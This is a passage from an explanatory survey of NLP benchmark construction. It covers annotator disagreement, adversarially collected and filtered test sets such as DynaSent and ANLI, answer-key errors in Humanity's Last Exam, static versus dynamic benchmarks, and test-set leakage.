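| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (1st overall) | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa (2nd) | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter (3rd) | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most frequent distribution in the training data | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

Opt-ICL is a large language model first trained on more than 40 datasets with a lot of annotator disagreement. For each prediction, its prompt included as many of the annotator's earlier labels as would fit. These examples greatly improved its results, while demographic details made almost no difference. Twinhter, a smaller BERT-style model, did best on the paraphrase and inference datasets, which have only 500 items each. Both datasets include the annotators' written explanations, which the leading systems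 used. DynaSent doesn't have these explanations.

The top three systems all predicted individual annotators' labels first and then combined the predictions. This approach may have succeeded partly because the samples were small. The target was the distribution of labels among the few people who had labeled each text, often four or five. A system given the annotators' identities can predict that distribution even if it can't predict how the public would label the text. Every annotator in the test data had appeared in training, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people. Even for known annotators, the gains were sometimes small. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most frequent label.

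### Can language models predict how people will split?

A language model that could predict the split from the text alone would save the cost of collecting a hundred votes. Ni, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), using hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with versions of DeepSeek-R1, an early-2025 reasoning model trained on problems with checkable answers. The models ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

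Asking a model what percentage of annotators would say yes worked much better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers. On examples with strong disagreement, reasoning models came closer to the human split than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons, and longer reasoning rarely helped. Yet asking an ordinary model to reason step by step usually improved its predictions, so reasoning itself isn't the problem. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the answers and found that those from reasoning models tended to be based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

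None of the models did well on the contested examples. The minority in each example made up between a third and a half of the annotators, so a fixed answer of 50% could never be off by more than 17 points. The average error for each type of model was between 19 and 29 points, depending on the dataset and the prompt. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models had no information that every example in the set was contested, but it shows how strongly their estimates favored one side. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human votes had lower errors on four of the five contested sets, but the best language models did better on hate speech.

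Using many models at once doesn't solve this. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 language models label 1,000 examples from each of ChaosNLI's three parts and compared the models' votes with the 100 human ones. They express the result as a number of people. If *h*ⱼ is the share of people who choose label *j*, the votes of *m* random people have an expected squared error of

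(1 − Σ *h*ⱼ²) / *m*

For a 60–40 split, the numerator is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16, or 0.48, so five votes have an expected error of 0.48/5, or 0.096. By this measure, the panel of 32 models was as accurate as 2.3 human votes on the MultiNLI examples, 3.8 on the SNLI examples and 3.4 on the stories. DynaSent's five votes per sentence would therefore be a better guide to opinion than the whole panel. Adding more models would hardly help, because they tend to deviate from people in the same direction. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar models would be as accurate as four human votes at most.

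Each model gave only a label, so the experiment doesn't show how well a panel would do if asked for percentages. Other papers also find a gap. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports it for emotions. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), models that handle both text and images matched human splits less well when the context was a picture than when it was a sentence. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), research on language models as annotators shows that they partly match human patterns of disagreement, to a degree that varies by model.

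### How many raters an evaluation needs

If people have to supply the votes, an organizer with a fixed budget must choose between more examples and more votes on each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to estimate how many ratings it takes to show that one model matches human judgments better than another. With 1,000 items and mean absolute error as the score, it took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, which is more than most test sets have. DynaSent's first-round test set has 18,000 votes on 3,600 sentences, enough to give only 720 sentences 25 votes each.

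The best balance between raters and items depended on the score. Extra raters helped more for mean absolute error, while extra items helped more for a score called Wins. Similarly, Li and colleagues cite a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about comparisons with two outcomes, a large enough budget can be better spent on labeling new items than on relabeling old ones. Five votes may therefore work well for comparing models by accuracy but poorly for comparing predicted distributions.

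Even 25 raters may be too few, because a rater's habits, such as strictness, affect every item they rate, so the errors don't cancel out as independent ones would. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's behavior across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, the chatbot safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset.

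### When someone has to decide

The strongest reason to keep a single label is that many systems have to act. A moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up, and a prediction that 40% of people will find it toxic doesn't settle which to do. Gordon and colleagues raise this objection to models that predict only a distribution, since the person in charge also needs to know who objects and why. Single labels also cost less to collect, and anyone can understand an accuracy score.

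A system can keep the votes until the last step and still reach a decision. Davani and colleagues recommend this approach, which lets the decision rule depend on how the labels will be used. If missing a complaint costs a restaurant chain three times as much as answering a review that didn't need a reply, the chain should respond whenever more than a quarter of readers would see a complaint. "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses" easily passes that threshold, since all five validators saw some criticism in it. A majority label of "mixed" would have left the chain guessing whether to respond. When the votes are close, the system can also pass the case to a person.

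A majority vote is a rule about whose opinion counts, though people seldom choose it for that reason. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on data annotation, argues that majority voting silences minority views, particularly in judgments of toxicity and safety. Jury learning makes the rule explicit but doesn't make it fair, because whoever picks the jury can pick one that gives the answer they want. Gordon and colleagues describe their method as progress in the hands of a "well-intentioned actor".

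For restaurant reviews, this choice matters little, and a majority label is usually enough. Publishing the votes alongside it, as Potts and colleagues did, takes almost no extra work once people have cast them. Because the votes can't be reconstructed from the label, publishing them lets anyone who later prefers another rule apply it.

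## What selecting for model errors does to a test set

A single gold label is less reliable in an adversarial test set than in an ordinary one, because a search for model errors also finds contested examples, on which careful annotators choose different labels. If annotators split evenly between positive and negative, the gold label depends on which of them happen to vote, and either answer has about a 50% chance of counting as an error. A better model makes fewer errors on clear examples but can't beat those odds on contested ones, so contested examples make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

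### How 5% of the examples become 72% of the errors

Suppose that 5% of all examples are contested and that the model misses half of them. Out of 10,000 examples, that gives 250 errors on contested examples, however good the model is. The number of errors on the 9,500 clear examples depends on the model:

| Error rate on clear examples | Errors on clear examples | Errors on contested examples | Contested share of errors | Contested share after validation |
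|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 250 | 34% | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | 250 | 72% | 34% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 250 | 96% | 83% |

The last column applies DynaSent's rule for test sentences, requiring at least four of five readers to agree with the writer's label. If half of all readers support that label on a contested example, 19% of contested examples pass. If 95% support it on a clear example, 98% of clear examples pass. Even so, with a model that misses 1% of clear examples, a third of the finished test set is contested, compared with 5% of the examples at the start.

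These inputs are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If 60% of readers support the writer's label on contested examples, the share after validation is 48% instead of 34%. Under ANLI's looser rule, the share would be 57%.

The calculation also assumes that writers use contested examples only as often as they naturally occur. But writers who earn a bonus for each confirmed error have a reason to seek them out. Against the model that misses 1% of clear examples, a contested example earns the bonus about 9% of the time even under the strict rule, compared with about 1% for a clear one. Writers can come to favor contested examples without cheating, by noticing which kinds of sentence work and writing more of them.

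Contested examples also limit later models' scores. If 34% of a test set is contested, a new model that gets every clear example right and half of the contested ones scores 83%. Its developers could easily conclude from the score alone that it still has a lot of room to improve on the task.

### When some labels are coin flips

Shirali and colleagues prove a related result in a formal model in which each round's training set mixes the original data with the errors of earlier models. They assume that a share δ of the original data has random labels, so no model can get more than half of that share right, and that one consistent rule determines the other labels. Here *e* is the most by which a model's error rate can exceed the lowest rate possible on its training data. They show that if δ is larger than *e*, the randomly labeled examples make up at least a constant share of the training data,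 as long as the number of rounds is at most a fixed multiple of δ/*e*.

The proof gives a concrete figure for the first model. The random examples' share of its errors is at least

1 / (1 + 2*e*/δ)

With δ at 5% and *e* at 1%, random labels account for at least 71% of the errors, close to the 72% in the table, which follows from the same reasoning. These errors supply half of the next round's training data, so random labels make up at least 38% of that data, up from 5%.

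The guarantee gets weaker in later rounds. After *t* updates, the proof guarantees a share of only

1 / (2(1 + 8*te*/δ))

With the same numbers, the lower bound is about 9% after three updates and below 5% after six, no more than the random examples' original share. It falls because the original data become a smaller part of the mixture, so a later model may make more mistakes on clear examples, and these dilute the random ones. The actual share could stay much higher than the bound. Shirali and colleagues warn that models trained on such data may do unexpectedly badly on the clear examples.

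The theorem assumes that annotators return exactly the model's errors, with no validators to discard any, and that the labels on the random part are pure chance. In practice, validators discard some examples, and contested examples usually lean toward one label. If 70% of readers favor a label, a model that always chooses it will disagree with the majority of five voters only about 16% of the time. Both differences make the problem milder, but writers who look for contested examples make it worse, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

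### Mixed sentiment as a tactic

Model 1, the target of DynaSent's second round, had no label for sentences that mix praise and criticism. Potts and colleagues report that writing such sentences was a common strategy for fooling it. One example is "That book was good. I need to get rid of it." The model labeled it neutral, while three validators chose mixed, one positive and one negative.

The share of training sentences with a mixed majority rose from 4.1% in the first round to 18.0% in the second. The tactic explains only part of this, because the first round's text came from Yelp reviews and the second's from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers wrote fewer neutral sentences, which fell from 48% of the training data to 13%. That drop isn't the whole explanation either, because the mixed share also rose among sentences with a positive, negative or mixed majority, from 10% to 24%. A clean test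 would have writers edit the same prompts with and without a model to fool.

At least three validators must agree that a sentence is mixed for it to have a mixed majority, so a mixed majority is also not quite the same as disagreement. The share of sentences with no majority barely changed, from 10.7% to 11.5%. DynaSent is therefore good evidence that writers exploit a gap in a model's set of labels, but weaker evidence that they produce more contested examples. Counting the three-to-two votes in the published data would be a better check of whether they do.

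The tactic did little direct harm to the test set, which excludes sentences that most annotators labeled "mixed" and sentences with no majority label. But it wasted effort, since about 30% of the second round's training sentences fall into those two groups.

### Filtering existing data with 18 models

Adversarial filtering makes a test set harder by removing from existing data the examples that a chosen model gets right. It is much cheaper than paying people to write attacks, so researchers can repeat it with many models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with 18 models, all now long outdated, ranging from a tiny relative of BERT to the largest versions of DeBERTa, which were among the best language-understanding models of 2021.

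They adapted an existing algorithm, AFLite, which works as follows:

1. Train the filter model on a small part of the training data, and use it to turn every example into a list of numbers.
2. Draw 64 random subsets of the training examples, and train a simple classifier on each, using only those numbers.
3. Have the classifiers label examples they did not train on, and remove those that at least 75% of them get right.
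4. Repeat with what is left, until a round removes few examples.

The original algorithm filters a whole dataset before it is split into training and test sets. Phang and colleagues wanted to study test data alone, so they passed the test examples through the same filter but never trained the classifiers on them. They used two inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set.

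Filtering made the tests harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, no model scored above 45%, where chance is 33%. The commonsense sets also became harder, but most models stayed well above chance.

SNLI and MultiNLI come with five annotators' labels for each example, so the researchers could also check how far people agreed on what was left:

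| Filter model | Agreement on MultiNLI | Agreement on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| MiniBERTa (the weakest) | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT (large) | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3 (large, the strongest) | 73.2% | 73.2% |

At least three of the five annotators had chosen each gold label in these datasets, so agreement could not fall below 60%. The strongest filter lowered agreement more than halfway from its original level to that minimum. The examples removed in the first pass had about 90% agreement, whichever model did the filtering.

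This is what the calculation predicts, since a better filter removes more of the clear examples and leaves a larger share of contested ones. Phang and colleagues note, however, that low agreement could mean an example is ambiguous, mislabeled, or so difficult that careless annotators get it wrong. A test set should keep the difficult examples, but agreement among five people can't separate them from the ambiguous or mislabeled ones. In any case, many of the gold labels are probably fragile, like those that changed when more votes were collected for ChaosNLI.

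### Unstable rankings and a penalty for the filter

People use benchmarks mainly to compare models, but the ranking of the 18 models changed with the choice of filter, most of all on the two inference datasets with strong filters. On the commonsense questions, better models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order also varied.

Phang and colleagues suggest that this instability may mean filtered sets are unreliable for ranking models, or may simply be expected when only very hard examples remain. Either way, the rankings are a poor basis for choosing between two models. With the strongest filters, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on the inference sets, where a few lucky answers can move a model several places. Contested examples probably add to the problem, because a model's score on them depends partly on which label happened to win the vote.

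The filter model also suffered an extra penalty. The researchers compared each model's rank on the full test set with its rank on the set it had filtered. Nearly every model fell, typically by several places. Only the weakest, which had little or no room to fall, kept their rank. The filter and the tested model were trained separately and shared only a pretrained base, so the penalty applies to every model built on that base.

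A mixed group of filter models might spread this penalty more fairly, but it would take more computing. It would not fix the low agreement, which appeared with every filter. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for the low-agreement examples and scoring models on the whole distribution. They also advise against using the filter model's score to judge how hard a test is.

### Weaker evidence on human-written attacks

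None of this shows directly what happens when people write the adversarial examples, because a writer can invent one that is both clear and difficult, while a filter can only choose among existing examples. Phang and colleagues also tested their models, trained only on ordinary data, on ANLI and the "Beat the AI" questions. Sets written against stronger models were harder for nearly all the models. On ANLI's second and third rounds, most models scored around chance, while RoBERTa, the target model in those rounds, scored clearly below it.

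That looks like the same extra penalty, but only two of the 18 models, BERT and RoBERTa, had also served as targets for writers, and neither was among the strongest filters, the ones that had distorted the rankings most. Phang and colleagues say they cannot draw strong conclusions from this part of their work. They also did not measure annotator agreement on the human-written sets, so their main finding about contested examples applies only to filtering.

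ANLI's records suggest that the effect was small at the time. Agreement fell only slightly between the first round and the third, and the linguist who reviewed a sample found few debatable examples. Models in 2019 still made many obvious mistakes, so writers didn't need to look for contested examples. According to the calculation, the effect becomes a problem when obvious mistakes are rare, and they are much rarer now.

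### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known recent benchmark to select for model errors. It rejected any question that leading models could answer. This rule favors questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong.

The effect could be large even if few contributors made mistakes. If 5% of the roughly 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and the models never gave the same wrong answer as the key, those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that went on to human review. The 5% is a guess, and some contributors surely submitted several versions of a question, but a modest error rate can grow more than fivefold in this way.

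The reviewers then had to catch these errors, which was difficult because few people can check an advanced chemistry question, whereas five crowdworkers can easily be found to vote on a restaurant review. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify an explanation if that would take more than about five minutes, but they did carry out further audits and offer a bug bounty to people who reported mistakes.

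In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the company checked the answers with its own literature-search agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation. The audit therefore found both wrong answers and contested ones, as one would expect from selecting for model errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

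The organizers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own check, which put expert disagreement with the answer key at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for questions in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if a single reviewer's objection is enough to count. The voting rule thus explains a large part of the apparent conflict with FutureHouse. The organizers also announced plans for HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

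### What correcting the answer key did to scores

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), working for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the explanation, and leading models attempted the question eight times to help find problems. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed fixable, two groups of experts independently proposed repairs, and a final reviewer chose between them or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

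More than 668 questions were probably sound. Many of the revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and many of the uncertain questions were in fields the team did not try to repair, such as engineering and the humanities.

The table shows percent accuracy on the text-only questions. "Revised questions" covers only those where the team changed the question or the answer. Newer models have since replaced all the models shown.

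| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
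| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

All the models gained 30 to 40 points on the revised questions and about 8 to 12 points overall, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only exam was revised. That is higher than the organizers' figure of 15.4%, though some of the changes fixed unclear wording rather than wrong answers. If the corrections are right, a model with perfect knowledge would have scored far below 100% on the original exam.

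The corrections separated two tied models but otherwise left the ranking on the full exam unchanged. Faulty questions seem to have lowered every model's score by a similar amount, so the original exam was more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring their knowledge. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

The original key also made models look more overconfident than they were. Models taking the exam report how sure they are of each answer, and calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and their accuracy. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, presumably because many of its confident answers originally marked wrong were correct. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty questions, models' confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on average. Low confidence might therefore help organizers decide which questions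 to recheck.

The audit may favor the models somewhat. Experts made the final decisions, but models helped flag suspicious questions and propose repairs. This process is more likely to find a wrong answer key when models disagree with it than when they make the same mistake as the key, and a reviewer who has seen a model's answer may be biased toward it. Some of the 30 to 40 points could come from these effects. An audit by experts who never saw the models' answers would show how many.

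Some corrections are hard to dispute. One question asks where the damage lies when the nerve that controls most eye movements is completely paralyzed. The original answer was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, and the new answer is the midbrain, where that nerve originates. Other corrections look more like taking a side. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. Another question asks how often the larger model should accept the draft if both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had run the test and seen a few rejections might still prefer the old answer.

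## How dynamic benchmarks compare with static ones

A corrected answer key improves any test, but Bowman and Dahl argue that a test made of model errors measures the wrong thing even when every label is right. They want researchers to build better static benchmarks instead, and they propose four criteria:

- A higher score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task. The test therefore has to cover the full range of language and skills the task involves, without artifacts that let a model do well some other way.
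- The labels should be correct, and the benchmark should have a sensible way of handling examples that people read differently.
- The test should be large enough and hard enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
- Of two otherwise equal models, the one with fewer harmful social biases should score higher.

They believed that no benchmark for a hard, broad language task met all four. They also conceded that static collection has its own problems. People don't ordinarily write contexts with matching hypotheses, experts favor the phenomena they already study, and crowdworkers produce too many easy, repetitive examples.

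Static and dynamic benchmarks can both fail to address bias. Bowman and Dahl suggest adding a separate test set for each kind of bias and reporting the results alongside the main score. SuperGLUE required such a test for gender, but most papers reporting SuperGLUE scores left out the result. Kiela and colleagues hoped to avoid this on Dynabench by having researchers upload their models, so that the platform could measure fairness automatically.

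### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl's main objection is that when a test is made of one model's errors, other models can score well by making different errors, whether or not they make fewer. Suppose a target model gets 200 of 1,000 ordinary examples wrong. Model B also gets 200 wrong, but its errors are unrelated to the target's, so only 40 of them are among the target's 200. Model C gets 100 wrong, all of which the target also missed. On a test made of the target's 200 errors, B would score 80% and C would score 50%, even though C makes half as many errors as B on the ordinary examples.

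| Model | All 1,000 examples | Only the target's 200 errors | Set on which the target scores one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 90% | 50% | 67% |

C makes half as many errors as B but scores 30 points lower on the adversarial test. DynaSent's design, in the last column, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A researcher could exploit this by, for example, pretraining a new model only on data that the target never saw, so that the two models' errors are less alike. Real models rarely share errors as completely as C and the target do, but Phang and colleagues found a similar penalty for nearly every model they used as a filter.

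On DynaSent, how models rank can depend on the round. In *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, a fine-tuned ELECTRA beat an unmodified GPT-4o 86.2 to 81.0 on round 1 but lost 77.3 to 80.1 on round 2. ELECTRA is more similar than GPT-4o to RoBERTa, the model that round 2's writers tried to fool, so it may share more of RoBERTa's weaknesses. However, ELECTRA's training data contained six times as many sentences from round 1 as from round 2, which could explain the reversal by itself.

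Kiela and colleagues recommend testing models on every round and on any good static test set. In the example, testing on every round ranks C above B once B has been a target too. If B's errors are also unrelated to C's, C would score 90% on a test made of B's errors and B would score zero. Over the two rounds, C would average 70% and B 40%. If researchers added only a static set to the first round and averaged the results, B would still lead by 80% to 70%, so they would have to report the two scores separately.

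A model that has never been a target keeps its advantage, and Kiela and colleagues accept this as "a very valid criticism". They suggest attacking a group of models with different architectures, which should approximate future models reasonably well if its members are good at the task. This spreads the penalty across several model families, but it doesn't help a new model that resembles the whole group, as many do.

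Bowman repeated the criticism in 2022 at a workshop that several of Dynabench's creators had helped organize. According to the abstract in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), he considered adversarial collection useful for gathering training data, finding conditions where models fail, and comparing models directly while people attack them. But he called it "essentially impossible" to use the method to build a static benchmark for comparing future models, partly because it can lower the rankings of systems that resemble the current best.

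### Skills that drop out of the test

A test made of a target model's errors also leaves out whatever that model did well. If the target never gets a negated sentence wrong, the test will contain no negated sentences, and a later model could fail on all of them without lowering its score. Similarly, in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, questions beginning with "when" were about a third as common among successful attacks on BERT as among ordinary questions.

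Kiela and colleagues worry about a related problem, in which writers concentrate on one weakness and newer models lose skills that earlier rounds tested. They would keep the old rounds, possibly with less weight, and they compare this to software testing, where it would be foolish to discard old tests just because someone has written new ones.

The old rounds of a dynamic benchmark may not test a skill that the first target model had already mastered. A static test set can test such a skill, even a set that models have saturated. A saturated set no longer shows which of two good models is better, but a sudden drop in a new model's score would still reveal that it had lost an ability.

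### Comparing scores from different years

Researchers can compare a 2026 score on a static benchmark with one from 2020 if they scored the models the same way and the questions haven't leaked. On a dynamic benchmark, a model that gets 70% on round 4 may be better than one that got 80% on round 2. Kiela and colleagues say this difficulty in comparing scores is probably the main obstacle to researchers adopting dynamic benchmarks.

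Kiela and colleagues argue that the field already copes with changing tests. WMT, a machine translation competition, releases new test data every year, and nobody expects a score from 2016 to be comparable with one from 2014. This works because WMT's main purpose is to compare systems entered in the same year. Measuring progress between years requires an extra step, such as running an old system on the new test. They wanted Dynabench to do this automatically with uploaded models, but that is possible only for models somebody can still run.

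### How many examples a score needs

DynaSent's round 2 test set has 720 sentences. If a model gets 80% of them right, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 720) = 0.015

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 points, either way, so the model's accuracy on sentences of this kind could plausibly be from 77% to 83%. On round 1, with 3,600 test sentences, the margin is 1.3 points. OpenAI's researchers had the same difficulty with GPT-3 on the small development set of ANLI's third round, where they estimated a standard deviation of 1.2 points (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020).

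A comparison of two models can be more precise, because both answer the same questions. Only the sentences that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up a share *d* of *n* sentences, the margin on a small difference is roughly

1.96 × √(*d*/*n*)

With 720 sentences, that is 2.3 points if *d* is 10% and 3.3 points if it is 20%. A one-point lead on round 2 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

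Bowman and Dahl say that a few thousand examples are typically enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same proportion of errors, takes about 100 times as many. This estimate is probably too high because two models that are almost always right also disagree less often. Detecting a difference ten times smaller would take 100 times as many examples if the rate of disagreement stayed the same, but only ten times as many if the models disagreed a tenth as often.

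An easy test needs a very large number of examples to separate good models. Adversarial selection raises the error rate, so a few thousand examples may be enough. Some of this benefit disappears if the errors come from examples whose labels annotators disagree on, because a better model can't do much better on those.

### What the examples cost

ANLI examples cost about $1.00 each, twice as much as SNLI's. For the price of 1,000 ANLI examples, an organizer could have bought 2,000 like those in SNLI, which would shrink the margin of error on a score by about 30%. But models of the time already scored above 90% on SNLI, so the extra examples would mostly have been ones that every good model got right.

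A static benchmark that meets Bowman and Dahl's standards is also expensive. They estimate that it takes at least 45 seconds to label an NLI example and a minute to write one. At $15 an hour, 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, or over $2 per example. DynaSent's labels cost only 2.5 cents each, but a validator would have to label a sentence every six seconds to earn $15 an hour at that rate.

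The cost of adversarial examples also rises as models improve. In the 2021 experiment with suggested questions, unaided writers needed 81 minutes for each confirmed error. At $15 an hour, that would be about $20 per error, excluding validators' pay. The most effective suggestions would have cut this to less than $3. Kiela and colleagues describe the extra expense as a bet that each adversarial example is worth more to researchers, and add that it could be "a bargain" if adversarial datasets last longer as benchmarks.

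### How long ANLI and DynaSent have lasted

Some static benchmarks are out of date almost as soon as they appear. When SuperGLUE's organizers asked researchers for difficult tasks in 2019, they had to leave out most of the submissions because BERT already roughly matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. A more recent example is *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test based on a detective board game. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the lower quartile of a group of computer science students to the top 14%. Its creators expect the best models to saturate the test by the end of 2026.

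ANLI has lasted much longer:

| Models | Published | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2022 | Round 2 | 33.9–35.4 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion parameters | 2022 | Round 2 | 36.6–39.7 |
| Large models, including Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | ANLI | 70 at most |
| Six open models, the smallest with about 4 billion parameters and the largest with 30 billion | 2026 | Round 3, no examples in the prompt | 45.5–61.5 |
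| The same six models | 2026 | Round 3, best choice of examples | 50.4–66.8 |

The 2022 scores come from *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) and the 2024 figure from *Lost in Inference* (2024). Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested the six open models, from the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families. The rows aren't directly comparable because the rounds differ and the most recent scores are macro-averaged F1, but chance is about 33 throughout. The smallest models in the 2026 test scored higher than a model more than 100 times their size did on round 2 in 2022.

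None of the 2026 models is close to the frontier, and published ANLI scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The strongest models may well have solved ANLI. It is still informative for small models. Without examples in the prompt, the larger model in each family beat the smaller one by at least 13 points. ANLI can also reveal weaknesses that don't show up on an easier test. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a method that replaces each text with a graph of its simplest claims. This lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI but by 9 to 14 points on ANLI.

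Faulty labels can also make a test last by keeping scores down, but they probably aren't the main reason here, at least for the small models. The agreement figures for ANLI's third round imply that the writers and validators chose the gold label about 89% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because their own votes decided the label, but it is still far above 67%.

MultiNLI seems much closer to its limit. *Lost in Inference* examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's errors on it and found some room for interpretation in every one. Correcting doubtful labels raised the models' average accuracy by more than five points. So a static test can also end up with mostly contested errors, even if no one selects for them.

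Models have caught up with DynaSent faster than with ANLI. After fine-tuning on sentences from DynaSent and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, GPT-4o did better without ELECTRA's predictions than with them, scoring 90.6 on round 1 and 89.0 on round 2 on its own. Potts and colleagues had estimated human performance at 88 and 90, and the one-point shortfall on round 2's 720 sentences is well within the margin of error. By their standard, models had more or less solved both rounds by January 2025, about four years after the dataset appeared. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 81.0 and 80.1, though some of the difference may reflect DynaSent's particular definition of neutral.

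This should have triggered a new round, but there is no sign that anyone released one. The 2025 experiments used the two original rounds. Dynabench began a fourth round of ANLI in 2020, yet the 2026 paper on graphs still describes ANLI as having three. Both datasets have remained in use as fixed tests, a purpose Bowman considers them unsuited to. ANLI's long use therefore shows that difficult examples can stay useful for years, but not whether adding rounds keeps a benchmark useful.

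### Leaked test questions

Any test set that stays online can end up in the training data of later models, which may then memorize the answers. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of AI agents that fix software bugs, describes benchmarks that are particularly exposed because their problems come from public code repositories, where anyone can find both the bug report and the fix. The survey recommends static benchmarks for comparing methods under stable conditions and dynamic ones for judging the newest models, for which leaks are the bigger concern.

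*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a study of 52 reasoning benchmarks, notes that researchers generally don't know whether benchmarks saturate because models get better or because the questions have leaked. NLI seems to be less affected by leaks than most tasks. *Lost in Inference* found that they had little influence on the benchmarks it examined, including ANLI.

New adversarial rounds protect against leaks because a model can't have memorized questions written after it was trained. The protection ends when the organizers publish the round. DynaSent's sentences, for example, are as exposed as those of any static benchmark. They have been public for years, so a model released in 2026 may have been trained on them.

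### New questions without an attack

Organizers can replace a benchmark's questions regularly without trying to fool any particular model. *LiveBench* (2024) introduced a test with questions based on recent mathematics competitions, scientific papers, news articles and datasets. Every question has an answer that a program can check. The organizers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, renewing the whole test roughly every six months. In the second update, they replaced 132 questions and kept the total at 1,000. *Position* (2026), a paper on how much evidence is needed to claim the best result, uses LiveBench scores for 58 models.

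LiveBench doesn't choose questions based on any model's errors, so it doesn't penalize models for resembling a target model. Replacing questions gradually also makes scores easier to compare over time, since consecutive versions share about five-sixths of their questions. Versions six months apart may share none, so a higher average score could mean that the newer questions are easier.

LiveBench has other weaknesses. Its creators acknowledge that frequent updates take steady work and computing power. It also has too few questions to distinguish models with similar scores in a single category. If its 1,000 questions were spread evenly over the six original categories, a score of 80% in one category would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Because every answer must be objectively checkable, the approach doesn't suit a task like DynaSent's, where the right answer depends on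 how people read a sentence.

*LiveXiv* (2024) tests models on questions about the text and images in new scientific papers. Some models ranked much lower on it than on three older static tests, possibly because they had seen the older questions in training. The tests also differ in content, so the lower rankings could also mean that these models were worse at reading scientific papers.

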